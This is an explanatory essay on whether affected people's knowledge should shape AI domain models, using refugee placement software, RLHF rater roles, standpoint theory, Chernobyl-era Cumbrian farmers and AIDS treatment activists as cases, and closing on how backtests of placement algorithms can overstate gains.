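# Whose Knowledge Should Shape an AI's Model of a Domain It Serves

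## What an AI learns about a domain, and from whom

An AI system that works in one field, such as refugee resettlement, health care or welfare advice, needs a domain model, which is a learned picture of the field's facts, its causes and what counts as a good outcome. This model comes from records, labels and tests, and somebody decided what to record, whom to ask for labels and what to test. The affected people, those whose lives the system's outputs change whether or not they use it, often had no part in those decisions. Researchers in computer science, philosophy, migration studies and public health have examined whether they should have a part and what difference it would make.

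### A family and a town

*Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes how nine non-profit agencies place families that the United States government has cleared for resettlement and that have no relatives in the country. The agencies meet every week or two to divide the families among themselves, and each agency then chooses one of its local affiliates for each family. The affiliates receive newcomers with help from churches, synagogues and mosques. Some have no translators, or no support for single parents. In 2017 one of the agencies, HIAS, began using software named Annie MOORE, which estimates each family's chances of employment in each community and recommends a place. HIAS staff make the final choice.

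Several groups of people know things that bear on that choice. The parents know what work they have done, including work they hold no certificate for, and they may know that a former neighbour now runs a bakery in Ohio. Families who came three years ago know which employers will take someone with little English, and whether the bus runs early enough for the first shift. Caseworkers have watched many families settle and can tell a slow start from a placement that is going wrong. Employers know which workers they will soon need. Of these groups, only statisticians can see how thousands of earlier arrivals fared across dozens of places.

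Only some of this reaches the software. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) lists the inputs to Annie MOORE as demographics, household structure, origin, language, health indicators and macroeconomic conditions. GeoMatch, a similar system from the Immigration Policy Lab at Stanford and ETH Zurich, started from country of origin, language, age, gender, education and restrictions on placement.

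The Swiss version of GeoMatch had less information about each refugee. According to *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026), the Swiss State Secretariat for Migration selected gender, age at arrival, marital status, size of the family group, date of arrival, nationality and native language as inputs. Its register has no data on education, occupational skills, earlier jobs or proficiency in the local language. Under the regular Swiss procedure, officials assign people to cantons from the records without meeting them, and consider refugees' wishes only under narrow legal exceptions, such as close family ties or health needs.

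So the family contributes a handful of register entries. Earlier arrivals contribute the same entries plus the months in which they had work, and employers appear only as the other side of those months. The reasons drop out. A man who gave up a good job because the last bus left at six looks, in administrative records of this kind, exactly like a man who never found one. (Administrative records are the data an agency collects in the course of its own work.)

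### Training data, reward model, evaluation

Human knowledge can enter an AI system through its training data, the judgments that guide its training, and the tests used to decide whether it is good enough.

The choice of target variable, the measured outcome that the system learns to predict or increase, matters at least as much as the choice of inputs. In Switzerland, the State Secretariat chose the share of months employed over the first three years. In the United States, the available data largely determined the choice. *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing* (2020) describes employment 90 days after arrival as the only outcome that resettlement agencies must report. The government assesses agencies on that figure, so affiliates collect it diligently, which makes it available for training. Ahani and Trapp (2021), in *Human-Centric Decision Support Tools*,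 note that researchers have proposed housing, education and health as further signs of integration, but that employment at 90 days is the only widespread indicator available in the United States.

Giving an AI system more information does not fix an objective that is too narrow. Suppose two towns offer a mother the same odds of a job, but only one has the specialist her son needs. A system that maximises employment would rank the towns equally, however much data it has about the son.

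Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn their domains less directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 lists the training material as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. What such a model has learned about claiming a disability benefit therefore depends on who wrote about it and where.

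Developers then shape the model further, and here raters come in: people who label, score or compare its outputs. Many are crowdworkers, whom developers recruit through an online platform or contractor and pay by the task or the hour. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers usually begin by training the model on example answers that people have written. Suppose the model is to advise benefit claimants, and a claimant asks what to do now that her working hours have gone up. The rest goes roughly like this:

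1. The model writes two answers. Both tell her, correctly, to report the change. One adds that she should keep dated proof of having done so.
2. A rater reads both and picks the better one. A large collection of such choices is preference data. Where several raters judge the same pair, the developer combines their choices, for instance by majority.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer raters prefer. It can then give a score to any answer, including answers that no rater has read.
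4. The first model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer's training procedure adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty usually keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the third step statistically, as using noisy human comparisons to estimate a hidden scale of how good each answer is. The estimate does not include the rater's reasons. A rater who once lost a payment because an office mislaid her paperwork may see at once why the sentence about dated proof is there, while one who has never claimed a benefit may take it for padding. In both cases the developer sees only which answer the rater chose, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a plain comparison may also hide how strongly the rater felt.

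Developers of commercial systems repeat this loop, updating the preference data and the reward model as they go. One variant, direct preference optimisation, trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In some methods another AI system makes the comparisons, often using written principles, so the human contribution comes from whoever wrote the principles. Anthropic still engages crowdworkers to choose between outputs, evaluate safety and carry out adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

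Evaluation gets less attention than it deserves. The usual test for a placement system is a backtest, which uses past data to estimate what would have happened if the system had been in use. If the target variable is employment, the backtest counts jobs. When Ahani and colleagues compared ways of allocating places, they treated the software's own employment estimates as the truth, which is reasonable for a narrow comparison of algorithms, and earlier work had already examined how well the estimates predicted real employment. But such a test could not reveal that a family had found work and was miserable. For a language model, somebody writes the test questions and the rubric, which lists the criteria a judge uses to score each answer, so an answer can fail only on a criterion that somebody thought to include.

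### What people know, what they want and who they are

Lived-experience knowledge is what a person knows about a situation from having been in it, rather than from training or records. In *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, Kahn and Kohli (2024) call people with this knowledge "experiential experts". They also describe "domain experts", who have training or a profession in a field such as law or data science. Their "experiential experts" category is slightly wider than the definition above because it also includes people close to someone who is living the experience.

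Kahn and Kohli take their example from Togo, where the government used machine learning on mobile phone metadata during the Covid-19 pandemic to decide who was eligible for cash payments. Specialists in privacy and development had raised concerns about surveillance, consent and the re-identification of individuals, while people in rural villages were concerned about what would happen if a spouse, the household or the rest of the village saw the data. Kahn and Kohli do not say that one group was right and the other wrong. They also admit that their first interviews went badly. Villagers often responded with blank stares when asked to imagine good and bad uses of phone data, but they had a lot to say when asked how they would feel if their husband or wife saw theirs.

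Professional expertise is what a person knows from training and practice in a role. The placement software Annie MOORE may flag a family as a mismatch because nobody at the affiliate speaks the family's language. A staff member who knows that another language spoken there is close enough can still lock in the placement. Ahani and Trapp designed the software to allow this. In the Immigration Policy Lab's *Streamlining Refugee Resettlement*, a data scientist on GeoMatch likewise describes a tool meant to draw on placement officers' "years of expertise".

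The two kinds of knowledge are not always easy to separate. A caseworker who once came as a refugee has both. In *Towards Experience-Centered AI* (2025), Gautam, Chandra and colleagues also count what health practitioners learn over years of practice as lived experience. That may be a fair account of how nurses learn, but it makes the term useless for asking whether patients know something that nurses do not.

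Kahn and Kohli illustrate the division of labour with an aeroplane: structural engineers should decide how strong the wings must be, and passengers should give their views on comfort. Most real cases are harder to divide. Whether employment after three years is the right goal for a refugee family depends partly on labour markets, which economists know more about, and partly on what makes a new life bearable, so it is hard to say in advance whose knowledge should decide it.

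A preference is different again, because it is what somebody wants. *Optimizing Sponsored Humanitarian Parole* (2023) introduced RUTH, a matching system for Ukrainians seeking sponsored entry to the United States that takes account of their preferences over locations. A family may rank a town first because they like the sea, or because a cousin there has promised the father a job. Knowing about the job would have improved a prediction of how well the family would do there, but the ranking alone does not reveal which reason they had. *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching* (Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller, 2019) distinguishes preferences from private information when it describes the shortcomings of a purely outcome-driven system, which ignores refugees' preferences and also makes no use of the private information they may have about where they would do well.

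Finally, demographic membership is a fact about which group a person belongs to, such as the nationality recorded in the Swiss register. An Afghan accountant who moved to Zurich on a work permit shares a nationality, and perhaps a language, with an Afghan refugee family, but she has never waited for an official to assign her a canton. Membership can help identify who is likely to have lived-experience knowledge, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular person has it.

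### Source, consultant, partner

People can be involved in a system to different degrees. They can be a source of data, while others decide what to take from them and what it means. They can be consulted, while others remain free to set their views aside. Or they can share control, so that some decisions require their agreement.

The Swiss trial of GeoMatch shows how these degrees of involvement can vary among the people around one system. Refugees were a source of data. Stanford's ethics board waived the requirement for their informed consent because the trial was part of routine placement and the analysis used administrative records. The researchers consulted the cantons on the trial's design and took input from placement officers on how the tool should fit their work. The State Secretariat controlled the inputs, the target variable and the constraints. The officers do not fit neatly into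 one degree, because they also had the final say on each placement but not on the system's objective, so it helps to consider involvement decision by decision.

Another question is who counts as a stakeholder. Ahani and Trapp argue that designers should listen closely to "stakeholders", who for Annie MOORE were HIAS leaders and practitioners. The same article describes a tool that assigns university students to project centres abroad. Its designers ran focus groups with the students and built the students' preferences into the match.

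Health researchers call the third degree "community-based participatory research" (CBPR). Community members share decisions about the research question, the methods, the interpretation and the use of the results. A study might qualify if patients helped decide what to measure, but not if they only answered a survey, however long.

### More accurate, more legitimate, both or neither

Does including affected people's knowledge make a domain model more accurate, more legitimate, both or neither?

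Accuracy depends on how well a model predicts its target variable and on how well that variable represents what matters in people's lives. A tip about the early bus might improve the prediction. If jobs held at day 90 often end at day 120, telling an agency so would help it judge the target. Legitimacy, by contrast, depends on whether the people subject to a decision have reason to accept it as properly made, even when they would have decided differently.

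*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three ways a developer may treat raters: as an extension of its own staff, as a source of evidence, or as an authority. OpenAI's researchers took the first view in 2022, when they wrote of training InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, that "we are aligning to our preferences". They also screened raters partly for agreement with themselves. The same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and Coyne reads this as treating them as a source of evidence. Raters with authority would be more like a legislature, in that the developer would have a reason to act on their verdict because of whom they represent.

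A developer that hires benefit claimants and then drops those who disagree with the in-house answers has included affected people but gained neither accuracy nor legitimacy from what they know. Treating their knowledge as evidence may make the model more accurate, but it doesn't change who controls the model. Giving claimants authority may make the model more legitimate without improving its predictions.

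The two aims also call for different people. Evidence about how a placement goes wrong should come from people who have been through one, and a varied group will probably notice more than a uniform one. On Coyne's account, authority comes from a random or representative sample of the general population, which in Switzerland would include very few refugees.

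## Arguments for and against giving affected people's knowledge special weight

There are two arguments for giving affected people's knowledge special weight, and people often confuse them. The first is that people inside a situation know things about it that others miss. The second is that people should have a say over what governs them, whether or not they know more than anyone else. An objection can defeat one argument without affecting the other.

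### The argument from knowledge

Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. Some facts about a situation are visible mainly to people who are in it.
2. Institutions tend not to record those facts.
3. An AI system learns its domain from records and from people's judgments, so it will not learn facts that appear in neither.
4. Some of the missing facts affect how people's lives turn out, so a domain model without them is wrong about something important.

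A developer who wants an accurate model therefore has a reason to ask affected people, but not yet a reason to believe them over anybody else. They would deserve that priority only if they knew more than the developer could learn from a caseworker or a good survey, and whether they do varies from fact to fact. For example, a refugee knows why he left a job but may have no idea why the factory closed.

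Philosophers have argued for decades about standpoint theory, which concerns what people can see from inside a situation. *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (Harding, 1993) traces the idea to Hegel, who held that the relation between master and slave is easier to understand from the slave's side, and to Marx and his followers, who developed that thought. Feminist thinkers took it up in the 1970s. One of Harding's examples comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women did most of the cleaning, feeding and nursing, which left men in the ruling groups free for abstract work. The better the women did this work, the less those men noticed that it was work. Researchers who started from the men's lives would hardly have thought to ask who did it, or why.

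Harding also explains why ordinary scientific checking does not catch this kind of omission. When several teams repeat an experiment, differences in their values show up in their results, but values they all share go undetected. Similarly, the US government assesses all resettlement agencies on employment at 90 days, so the agencies could audit one another's figures without learning whether that is a sensible goal.

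Harding concludes that the lives of marginalised people supply research problems, but that the answers often lie elsewhere, for instance in the conduct of policymakers. This is a narrower claim than standpoint theory's reputation suggests. Researchers also don't have to belong to a group to start from its situation. Hegel, for example, analysed the relationship between master and slave from the slave's position without having been a slave. For AI, this strongly supports involving affected people in choosing the target variable or writing the rubric, but gives much weaker support to treating their labels as correct.

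In *Why Standpoint Matters*, Wylie (2003) separates two claims. The situated knowledge thesis holds that people's social position shapes and limits what they know. The inversion thesis adds that people whom society treats as ignorant may know some things better than those above them. Wylie's main example is Blanche, a black housecleaner in a murder mystery by Barbara Neely, who works out more about the crime than her rich employers or the investigators do. The family talks freely in front of her because they think she does not count. She has also spent years learning to read employers, since her living depends on it, and she has no stake in their version of events.

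Wylie and Sismondo report in *Standpoint Theory* that critics usually say the theory has to treat all members of an oppressed group as alike and that it overstates the value of their perspective. Wylie rejects both views and doubts that any standpoint theorist held them. In her account, no position brings knowledge automatically, and people achieve a standpoint by thinking critically about their position and how it affects what they and others know.

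Susan Hekman, another feminist theorist, had complained that standpoint theorists never gave an argument for ranking some positions above others. Wylie replies that people judge knowledge by several standards and cannot maximise them all at once. An account can fit one place in fine detail, as a family's description of its first year in a town does, or it can hold across many places, as GeoMatch's estimates do. More detail often means less breadth, and vice versa. A developer may need either, depending on the question. This is the most defensible form of the theory, but it is modest, because it gives no general reason to rank affected people's knowledge above everyone else's.

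Miranda Fricker's book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) helps to explain why institutions fail to record what insiders know. Fricker describes testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. A benefits officer who assumes that claimants exaggerate will write down less of what they say. She also describes hermeneutical injustice, in which people lack the concept they need to understand an experience or explain it to others, because people like them had little part in forming society's shared concepts. One of her examples is Carmita Wood, who left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. The term "sexual harassment" was not yet in use when Wood applied for unemployment insurance and had to explain why she had left. Under pressure, she said her reasons were personal, and the office turned her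 down.

A system trained on that office's files would learn that Wood quit for personal reasons. But the example also counts against the view that asking affected people is enough, because Wood could not have supplied the missing fact on a rating form either. She and other women found words for what had happened to them by meeting and comparing their experiences, which takes much longer than a survey.

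Gautam and colleagues try to apply such ideas to AI development with a framework called LEAF. They describe lived experience as retrospective, emotional and contextual, sort it into themes such as sense of self, health, cultural identity and learning, and recommend drawing on it from design through evaluation. They present it as a complement to data that can help find blind spots and harms. LEAF is a synthesis of existing literature, so it gives reasons to expect better systems but no measurements of whether they result. Its definition of a "user" covers both the person who operates a system and the person who consumes its output, such as a nurse who operates a health chatbot and a patient who receives its advice. A refugee family whose canton an official chose with GeoMatch fits that definition poorly, although Gautam and colleagues say that the people a system affects matter more than the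 people who use it.

### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Government scientists first said there would be no effects. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep for three weeks, after which it extended the ban indefinitely. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), Wynne reports what hill farmers said about these events in long interviews.

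The scientists had relied on observations of alkaline clay, which binds caesium. The hills have acid peat, where caesium stays mobile and passes through the grass back into the lambs. The scientists also knew little about hill farming. They advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but there is so little of it that, as one farmer said, it would "be reduced to a desert in days". They fenced sheep into plots treated with the mineral bentonite to test whether it would bind the caesium. The farmers had warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition behind a fence and ruin the experiment. The scientists later quietly abandoned it for the reason the farmers had given.

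The bentonite trial fits the argument from knowledge closely. The farmers' expertise was unwritten, passed down by word of mouth and apprenticeship, and leaving it out spoiled the trial. But the more damaging mistake was about soil chemistry, and the farmers did not correct it. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known about this mistake and had warned the government. If so, the government needed to listen to different professionals as well as to the farmers.

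Many farmers also suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear plant on the nearby coast, where a fire in 1957 had spread contamination that the authorities were slow to admit. The scientists said that the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 in the samples matched fresh fallout from Chernobyl, which was about two to one. The ratio in material from Sellafield would be about ten to one, because caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137 and old material contains relatively little of it. The scientists later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

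So the farmers were partly right, though some of their reasons were better than others. One farmer pointed out that steam from the cooling towers met the hills just where the contamination was worst, which is suggestive at best. A better reason was that the same experts had already been confident and wrong about whether there would be any effects and how long the ban would last. Anyone could have tracked these mistakes, but the farmers had more reason to.

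Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, follows the restrictions to their end in June 2012, after 26 years. At their height they covered about 9,000 farms. Over time farmers helped the monitoring teams and discussed the readings with them, which Nisbet credits with restoring some of their dignity. In 1997 farmers and other interested parties considered alternatives to the controls, such as dosing sheep with Prussian Blue to reduce their uptake of caesium, but rejected them for reasons including harm to the environment and to the image of upland lamb.

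The controls ended because specialists realised that everyone had been measuring contamination in the meat when they should have been measuring the dose people received from eating it. Officials had kept a limit of 1,000 becquerels per kilogram of meat long after the emergency for which it was meant. The Food Standards Agency then estimated that a person who ate a lot of this lamb would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts of radiation a year, against a reference level of 1. Two decades of consultation had mostly favoured continuing the tests.

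### AIDS activists and clinical trials

*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes outsiders who changed how scientists worked. In the late 1980s, American researchers testing AIDS drugs wanted clean data, so they preferred patients who resembled one another and excluded many who had taken other medicines. Terry Sutton, an activist with an infection that threatened to blind him, could not join a trial because he had already tried another drug for it. According to the activists, some patients lied to get into trials, and others secretly took additional medicines during them. The patients were the ones who knew that the data were much less clean than they looked.

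The activists argued for broader entry rules, more varied participants and permission to take other medicines, and they won support for all three. Their inside knowledge was only part of the reason. Doctors were already debating how trials should be run. Alvan Feinstein, a professor of medicine at Yale, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which aim for uniform groups and unambiguous results, from "pragmatic" trials, which accept the variation found in ordinary practice. The activists also taught themselves the science. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for the protest group ACT UP. The activists also had power, because they could bring more than a thousand demonstrators to a government agency and because researchers needed patients to enrol in trials and follow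 the rules.

Later, as hopes of a quick cure faded and doubts grew about the existing drugs, several leading activists moved back towards strictly controlled trials because they badly wanted to know whether the drugs worked. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996), a book-length history of these events, concludes that "no party has had all the answers".

Both cases show that people in a situation can know something important that qualified experts have missed, but not how often this happens. Wynne and Epstein chose their cases because they were remarkable, and there is no comparable literature on affected people who confidently gave experts advice that turned out to be wrong.

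### Whose experience counts as expertise?

Cases like these have popularized the phrase "lay expertise", but the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans dislike it. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), they argue that the Cumbrian farmers were experts without certificates, and that being a member of the public does not in itself qualify anyone. They distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to contribute to a field's work, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold a serious conversation with the people who do that work. In their view, someone with neither has no special claim on the technical part of a decision but keeps a citizen's rights in the political part.

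The farmers' knowledge of grass and fences passes this useful test, but the theory about steam from the cooling towers doesn't. People can also learn enough to pass it. Douglas Richman, a virologist, told Epstein that he would have punished a medical student for a talk as inaccurate as Harrington's first one to the researchers, but that Harrington had since become a sophisticated contributor. A welfare claimant who has appealed against three decisions and knows what evidence a tribunal looks for would pass easily. A claimant who has filled in a single form, successfully, can say how it felt but not much about how the system works.

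Any test of affected people's knowledge requires someone to judge who passes, and that person can misjudge them. Brenda Lein, an activist with a mohawk, found that researchers assumed she knew nothing until they heard her speak. Carmita Wood would have failed such a test before she had the words for what had happened to her.

The test may also cover only part of a dispute. Wynne (2008) complains that Collins and Evans, among others, misread his work, and asks whether such disputes are about expertise or about the public's concerns and meanings. They can be about both. Someone who knows the local buses can say whether the last one leaves at six, but no expert knows whether a family should live two hours from the nearest mosque in return for a slightly better chance of a job.

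### The argument from authority

The argument from authority holds that affected people should have a say whether or not they know more than the experts. A surgeon understands an operation far better than her patient does, but she still needs the patient's consent. Many political theorists apply the same reasoning to groups and hold that the people a decision affects should share in making it. Better predictions would not meet this requirement. Even if GeoMatch placed every family perfectly by the Swiss government's measure, the families could still object that nobody had asked them what the measure should be.

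Coyne holds that raters with authority can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer, while raters who only supply evidence cannot. A single rater has no such authority, and even a representative group probably has it only if the developer has agreed to be bound by its verdict.

It is harder to say whose authority should count. If everyone affected should get a say, refugees have a strong claim over placement, but so do the cantons that pay for services and the neighbours and employers who receive the newcomers. Refugees would be a small minority on any proportional panel, and Coyne mentions that some people think such minorities should have influence beyond their numbers. How much more influence is a political question, since no sampling method determines the right amount.

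Each role Coyne describes calls for a different way of collecting preference data. The evidence role should be split in two, because raters' judgments can be evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Coyne gives no sample sizes, so the column on numbers is inferred from the logic of each role.

| Role of the raters | Who should rate | How many | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
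| Extension of the developer's staff | People who judge as the developer would | Enough to get through the work | Treat it as error and correct it against the developer's own labels |
| Evidence about facts | People in a position to know, from varied situations | More, provided that each is usually right and they judge independently | Find out whether someone is mistaken or has seen what others missed |
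| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Enough to estimate how many hold each view | Keep the proportions, which are the finding |
| Authority | A random or representative group | Enough to stand for the public, never one person | Settle it by a fair rule, such as a majority vote |

A single system may need all four. For a chatbot that advises benefit claimants, the developer can reasonably decide the tone. Whether offices lose paperwork is a question of fact, and whether claimants find a certain phrase insulting depends on their views. Whether the chatbot should take sides on a proposed benefit cut is the sort of political question that Coyne would give to a representative body. Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate data on different qualities, instead of one overall judgment of which answer is better.

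When raters are used as evidence about facts, Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem shows how the size of the group matters. If raters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With raters who are right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven 92%. But if each rater is right less than half the time, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows. If people who have never claimed a benefit saw the value of keeping dated proof only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven would be right about 25% of the time, and a larger group would do worse. A single claimant who was right 80% of the time would be more reliable than a majority of any number of these raters.

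Adding two such claimants to the eleven and taking a majority vote would raise the group's accuracy only to about 38%. Coyne calls this kind of design self-defeating, because the developer recruits people for their different experience and then averages it away. Agreement between raters, which Coyne accepts as a check on quality for factual questions, is also less useful here. It is reassuring when everybody can see the fact, but people who have never claimed may agree only because none of them knows it.

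### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to relying on experience is that one case cannot show averages or causes, and this objection is largely right. A refugee who found work within four months cannot tell from this alone whether four months is fast, or whether the town, a helpful cousin or luck made the difference. Wylie accepts the point and quotes the philosopher Uma Narayan, who observes that oppressed people may lack a causal analysis of their own oppression, partly because that oppression has kept them from education. Workers in an export factory know in detail how managers squeeze more work out of them, but they may not know why the company moved the factory to their district.

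The case for relying on statistical knowledge is strong here, and more testimony cannot replace it. But an average depends on the cases that go into it. AIDS patients could not learn from their own illness whether a drug worked, but they could tell researchers that people in the trial were taking other drugs, which anyone interpreting the average needed to know.

Another objection is that belonging to a group does not guarantee knowledge, as the example of the Afghan accountant in Zurich illustrates. Standpoint theorists agree, as do Collins and Evans, and at least one evaluation of AI systems found that community membership did not predict factual familiarity. A developer who wants to understand benefit appeals should therefore look for people who have appealed, and then check what they know. Recruiting by ethnicity or postcode without checking is cheaper, which is probably why it is tempting.

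In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò criticises a habit of deference, in which well-placed people hand the conversation to anyone present who belongs to a marginalised group. One problem is that someone has already decided who is present. A refugee on an AI company's advisory panel probably speaks the company's language well and has time to attend, and so differs from many other refugees in ways that are relevant to the advice. Another problem is that deference relieves everyone else of the work of finding out what is true.

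Epstein's account supports this. The leading treatment activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men. One activist later said, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." As they gained expertise, a gap opened in the movement between "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists. Táíwò's remedy is to build things together, as in Flint, Michigan, where residents who knew something was wrong with their water worked with scientists who had the laboratories to prove it. For an AI developer, that would mean paying affected people for their time, going where they are, and then testing what they report.

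Members of a community also disagree with one another. Some younger farmers in Nisbet's account saw the radiation tests as a necessary evil that kept customers confident, while their elders had felt betrayed by the officials who imposed them. When the government proposed to end the controls, a few Welsh farmers worried that this would damage the reputation of their lamb. Harding expects such conflict and says that feminist knowledge has started from many different women's lives, some of them opposed to one another. Asking affected people is still worthwhile, but their disagreement is a good reason to distrust anyone who reports what "the community" wants. If a developer keeps only the result of a majority vote, a sentence that 30% of claimants find humiliating will be recorded as acceptable, and the developer won't know that they objected.

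The last objection comes from supporters of participation. Mona Sloane and colleagues, in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn that organisations can use it to look legitimate while keeping all the power. They point out that much participation in machine learning is work, such as labelling data, that people often do for little or no pay and without knowing its purpose. Consultation may be no better if it happens only once, after everything has been decided. They argue that participation is just only when it involves long-term relationships and gives participants some control.

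Coyne also warns that a developer may claim to rely on independent experts or public representatives while overruling them whenever it likes. If the system then does harm, part of the blame seems to fall on people who never controlled it. The AIDS activists eventually avoided this because they had full votes on the committees overseeing drug development, and because trials could not run without patients. Benefit claimants who rate chatbot answers at home have neither advantage. A company that promises them influence should be able to name a decision it would have made differently without them.

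### Which disputes evidence could settle

Researchers could settle much of this debate by measurement. They could test whether claimants reviewing advice catch errors that professional advisers miss, and whether refugees who arrived earlier predict failed placements better than caseworkers do. They could also compare a panel's members with the people they are supposed to represent. In health research, they have already measured some effects of participation.

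Such tests would seriously weaken the argument from knowledge if they showed that a few extra fields in a register captured everything affected people had to add, or that these people's contributions did not improve predictions even of outcomes they had chosen themselves. A test that counted only jobs would be unfair.

No experiment could show how much chance of a job a family should give up to live near a mosque, or whether its wishes should outweigh those of the canton that pays for its schooling. A survey can measure what refugees would choose and how much they differ, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to give those choices. A single decision often involves both factual questions and value judgments. The radiation dose from Cumbrian lamb was measurable, and the farmers had no special insight into it. Whether so small a risk justified another year of making the farmers gather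 every flock for testing was a judgment about whose burden mattered.

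## Refugee placement systems trained on administrative records

GeoMatch and Annie MOORE model resettlement almost entirely from administrative records, and agencies in several countries have used such software to place thousands of refugees. They are therefore a good test of how well a domain model can perform without input from the people it affects.

### From a register to a town

The method behind GeoMatch appeared in the journal *Science* in 2018, when Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, described it for the United States and Switzerland. Annie MOORE follows the same outline:

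1. The developers collect records of earlier refugees, with each person's background, date of arrival, assigned place and later employment.
2. They train a model to predict employment from background. GeoMatch has a separate model for each place, so the same trait can count for more in one place than in another. In Switzerland, for example, speaking French helps a refugee more in a French-speaking canton than in a German-speaking one. Every new arrival then gets a predicted chance of work in every place.
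3. Families move together, so the software turns the members' chances into one score for each family in each place. GeoMatch uses the chance that at least one member finds work. If a husband's chance is 0.60 and his wife's is 0.20, the chance that both fail is 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32, and the family scores 0.68. Annie MOORE's developers add the chances up instead, which gives 0.80.
4. An optimisation program looks for the assignment with the highest total score over all families, within the limits on how many each place can take.

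The last step can send somebody to a worse town on purpose. Take two people and two towns with one place each:

| | Chance of work in town X | Chance of work in town Y |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Person 2 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

If person 1 goes to X and person 2 to Y, the expected number of jobs is 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65. If they swap, it is 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85. The program sends person 1 to Y, even though she is more likely to find a job in X, because going to Y lowers her chance by 0.10 and would lower person 2's by 0.30.

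Neither person can give the program any information. Suppose a garage in X has promised person 1 a job, so her real chance of employment there is 0.95. Placing her in X now gives the best total, 1.10 expected jobs, which is 0.25 more than the program's choice gives. Her knowledge would have improved the result even by the program's own measure.

Refugee families arrive over many months, and officials must place each one without knowing who will come next. A place given to one family is no longer available to a later family that might need it more. The Dutch version of GeoMatch accounts for this by combining a family's chance of finding work in a region with an estimate, based on simulated families, of what the place would be worth to later arrivals. It also corrects for regions that are filling too fast or too slowly.

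The predictions are reliable only if officials' past decisions did not depend on things missing from the records. Bansak and colleagues stated this condition in 2018 and argued that the United States and Switzerland both met it. American placement officers decide before refugees arrive and without interviewing them, and Switzerland distributed asylum seekers at random in proportion to each canton's population. If officers had instead spent years sending people to towns where a cousin had a job offer for them, without recording the cousin, the model would overestimate how well other refugees would do there and recommend those towns to people without such connections. The records are therefore most useful for training where officials have listened to refugees least.

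### What the backtests measured

To test the algorithm on past American cases, the GeoMatch team used the records of 33,782 working-age refugees whom one large agency had resettled between 2011 and 2016. They held back the 919 who arrived in the third quarter of 2016 and had no family or other ties that fixed their destination. The algorithm hypothetically reassigned these people, giving each location as many cases as it had actually received. Of the 919, 34% had work after 90 days, and the predicted share under the new assignment was 48%, a relative gain of about 41%.

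The Swiss backtest used 22,159 people with subsidiary protection, the country's largest category of refugees, and held back 888 who arrived in 2013 for testing. Their actual employment rate in the third year was 15%, and the predicted rate under the algorithm's placements was 26%, a gain of about 73%. Annie MOORE's developers ran a similar test on 496 refugees and estimated gains of 22% to 38%.

None of these refugees were actually reassigned. The 34% and 15% are their real employment rates, while the 48% and 26% are forecasts from the same models that chose the placements.

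Using the same model to place refugees and to evaluate the placements can overstate the benefit, because of a bias that statisticians call the winner's curse. If a refugee's true chance of work is 0.35 in each of 43 towns, the model's estimates will be a little too high for some towns and a little too low for others, and the optimiser will tend to pick a town where the estimate is too high. Evaluating the placement with the same model will then show a gain, even though the refugee's chance of work is the same in every town.

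*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* tests how large this false gain can be. It simulates an American agency with 43 locations, using the refugee characteristics published in 2018, and generates job outcomes so that no assignment can do better than any other. The 2018 method still estimated gains of about 60%. Retraining the models on resampled data, as Annie MOORE's developers had done, did not remove the effect. Developers have to smooth such models to keep them from fitting noise, and smoothing can produce the same errors each time the models are retrained.

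The simulation proves that this kind of backtest can show a large gain where there is none. GeoMatch may still have an effect, since real towns may well differ in the ways the simulation left out.

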